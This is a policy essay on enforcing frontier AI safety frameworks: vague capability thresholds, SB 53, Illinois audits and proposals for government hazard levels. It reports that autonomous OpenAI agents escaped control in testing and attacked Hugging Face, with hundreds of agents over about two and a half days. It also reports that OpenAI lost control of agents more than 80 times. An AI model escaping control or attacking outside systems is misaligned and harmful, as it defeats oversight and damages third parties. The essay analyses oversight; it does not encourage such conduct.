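Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether legal incentives lead to vaguer drafting. The US Federal Trade Commission has treated broken privacy policies as deception since the late 1990s, and companies now use "may" heavily in those policies, though nobody can say how much of this is due to enforcement. American courts used to accept a government agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulations unless it was plainly wrong. Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the leading 1997 decision for this practice, later complained that it encouraged agencies to write vague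 rules. But when the legal scholar Daniel Walters looked for this effect in decades of regulations, he found no measurable increase in vagueness. AI companies seem closer to the privacy case, since agencies aren't fined for breaking their own rules.

Whether vague wording benefits a company depends largely on how judges interpret the frameworks. In contract disputes, they often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, which would remove most of the benefit. When they impose penalties, they usually want the defendant to have had fair notice of what was forbidden, so doubtful wording helps the company. SB 53 slightly favors the company by exempting statements about compliance that were reasonable and made in good faith. The European Code tends to favor the other side because it says to interpret commitments by their purpose, given how fast AI develops (quoted in Institute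 for Law & AI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

### The Hugging Face attack in court

Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 that outside experts thought the models that attacked Hugging Face might have crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, which would have required a pause. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, as only High. The experts could say so in public, but they had no way to obtain a ruling. (The UK institute's later tests, which Sol failed, support OpenAI's rating for that model. They don't settle the matter for the unreleased one.)

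Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. The statute counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Late in the bill's passage, legislators had limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed his broader 2024 bill instead. The threshold is clearly under-inclusive, because a reporting duty is supposed to warn the state before anyone dies and a near miss is the most useful warning.

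California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under laws older and more general than SB 53. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's ban on unfair competition and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure.

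OpenAI's promises matter in this suit as evidence of deception. Bonta doesn't have to prove that a model crossed a capability threshold to show that the company misled people about its test environment. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, it would take 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, which would come to about $200,000 per defendant if each counted as one violation. A court could count the violations very differently, for instance by the number of customers misled.

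*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, and wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The order would matter more than the money. OpenAI says he has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

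No known enforcement action has been based on a capability threshold. The only public dispute about one, over GPT-5.3-Codex, has so far not gone beyond an accusation.

### Who checks the findings now

Most outside review depends on the company's consent. OpenAI commissioned an independent report after the Hugging Face attack. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for hacking skill, and its support for Astra's Critical rating is probably the best example of an outsider checking a threshold finding. It published that result three months after OpenAI released the model.

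Anthropic has gone further in one respect by starting to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access to the company similar to that of employees. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Unlike readers of the final report, embedded evaluators can see a threshold decision as staff make it. But a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can presumably also ask them to leave.

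The European Code asks signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models. It makes exceptions for models that are at least as safe as one already assessed, and for companies that have searched and found nobody suitable. California only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments.

An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly audits from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators later removed the audits to meet opponents' concerns. Illinois's law requires them from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three laws together to act as a national standard.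 However, the developer will hire the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to accept a reading of a phrase like "significantly help" that favors the developer. A company with a bad threshold can also pass a compliance audit by following it.

### Hazard levels set by government

*Trust but Verify* would keep company-written frameworks but strengthen verification. Singer and colleagues want California to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in a framework as a choice the state still has to make. Requiring more detail would be the simplest answer to vague thresholds.

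*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that the federal government set the thresholds instead of the companies. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners stationed inside the leading companies would then test whether the safeguards matched each model's risk.

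This would meet Coke's objection to a party judging its own case. It would also impose the same duties on companies with equally dangerous models, which no American law now does.

The proposal borrows its scale from nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. A nuclear site can compare its radioactive material with a published table of quantities, while the agencies would have no such quantity for AI. They would have to choose between compute, which is a poor proxy, and vague terms like "functionally substitute". Officials with no stake in the outcome would not be tempted to read such terms generously, but they would find them as hard to apply as Anthropic did.

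Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the whole frontier. Earlier, in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test for a defined list of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with authority to act on them. Coverage would depend mainly on capability, with revenue and spending thresholds to catch very large developers. A leading company has an interest in rules that it already meets and its competitors don't, though this is no reason to think the rules are bad.

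Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *AI*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, Parekh (2026) describes the prospect as a federal floor, which would leave states free to go further.

### Capacity, secrecy and speed

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises the problem of capacity in its comments on a proposal to require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release. Under that proposal, the centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would therefore delay companies slightly without preventing any releases.

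In partial reply, the institute also argues that with only about five frontier companies, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from nothing. If each company releases four important models a year and each assessment takes a team six weeks, there would be 120 weeks of work a year, enough for three teams. Releases tend to come in clusters, so the government would need more teams than that, but still a small number for a government. Hiring would be harder, because the people it needs could earn far more at the companies they would test. After working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer joined Anthropic and an adviser joined OpenAI, though another writer went to California's Office of Emergency Services.

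Companies also worry about confidentiality, which was one of Karnofsky's reasons for going slowly with outside review. Governments have handled similar worries in banking, where examiners see confidential records and face prosecution for leaking them. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law. That protects the companies, but the public must trust the officials instead of reading the reports itself. The alternative is that companies disclose little, as Bonta alleges OpenAI did when it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

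An examiner inside an AI company would need the power to stop a release, or a quick way to reach someone who has it, because access alone doesn't guarantee action. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its Federal Reserve supervisors, who had seen many of its problems but hadn't forced it to fix them in time.

The hardest objection to answer is that a hazard scale could quickly go out of date. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and released its first Critical one in September, so a scale that took six months to write would have been nearly out of date for hacking when it appeared. The agencies could reply that a scale would last longer if it fixed only the levels of harm and left examiners to choose the tests. Examiners would then apply a standard, much as the officials who once granted bank charters did, and companies would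 lose some of the predictability they now get from writing their own thresholds.
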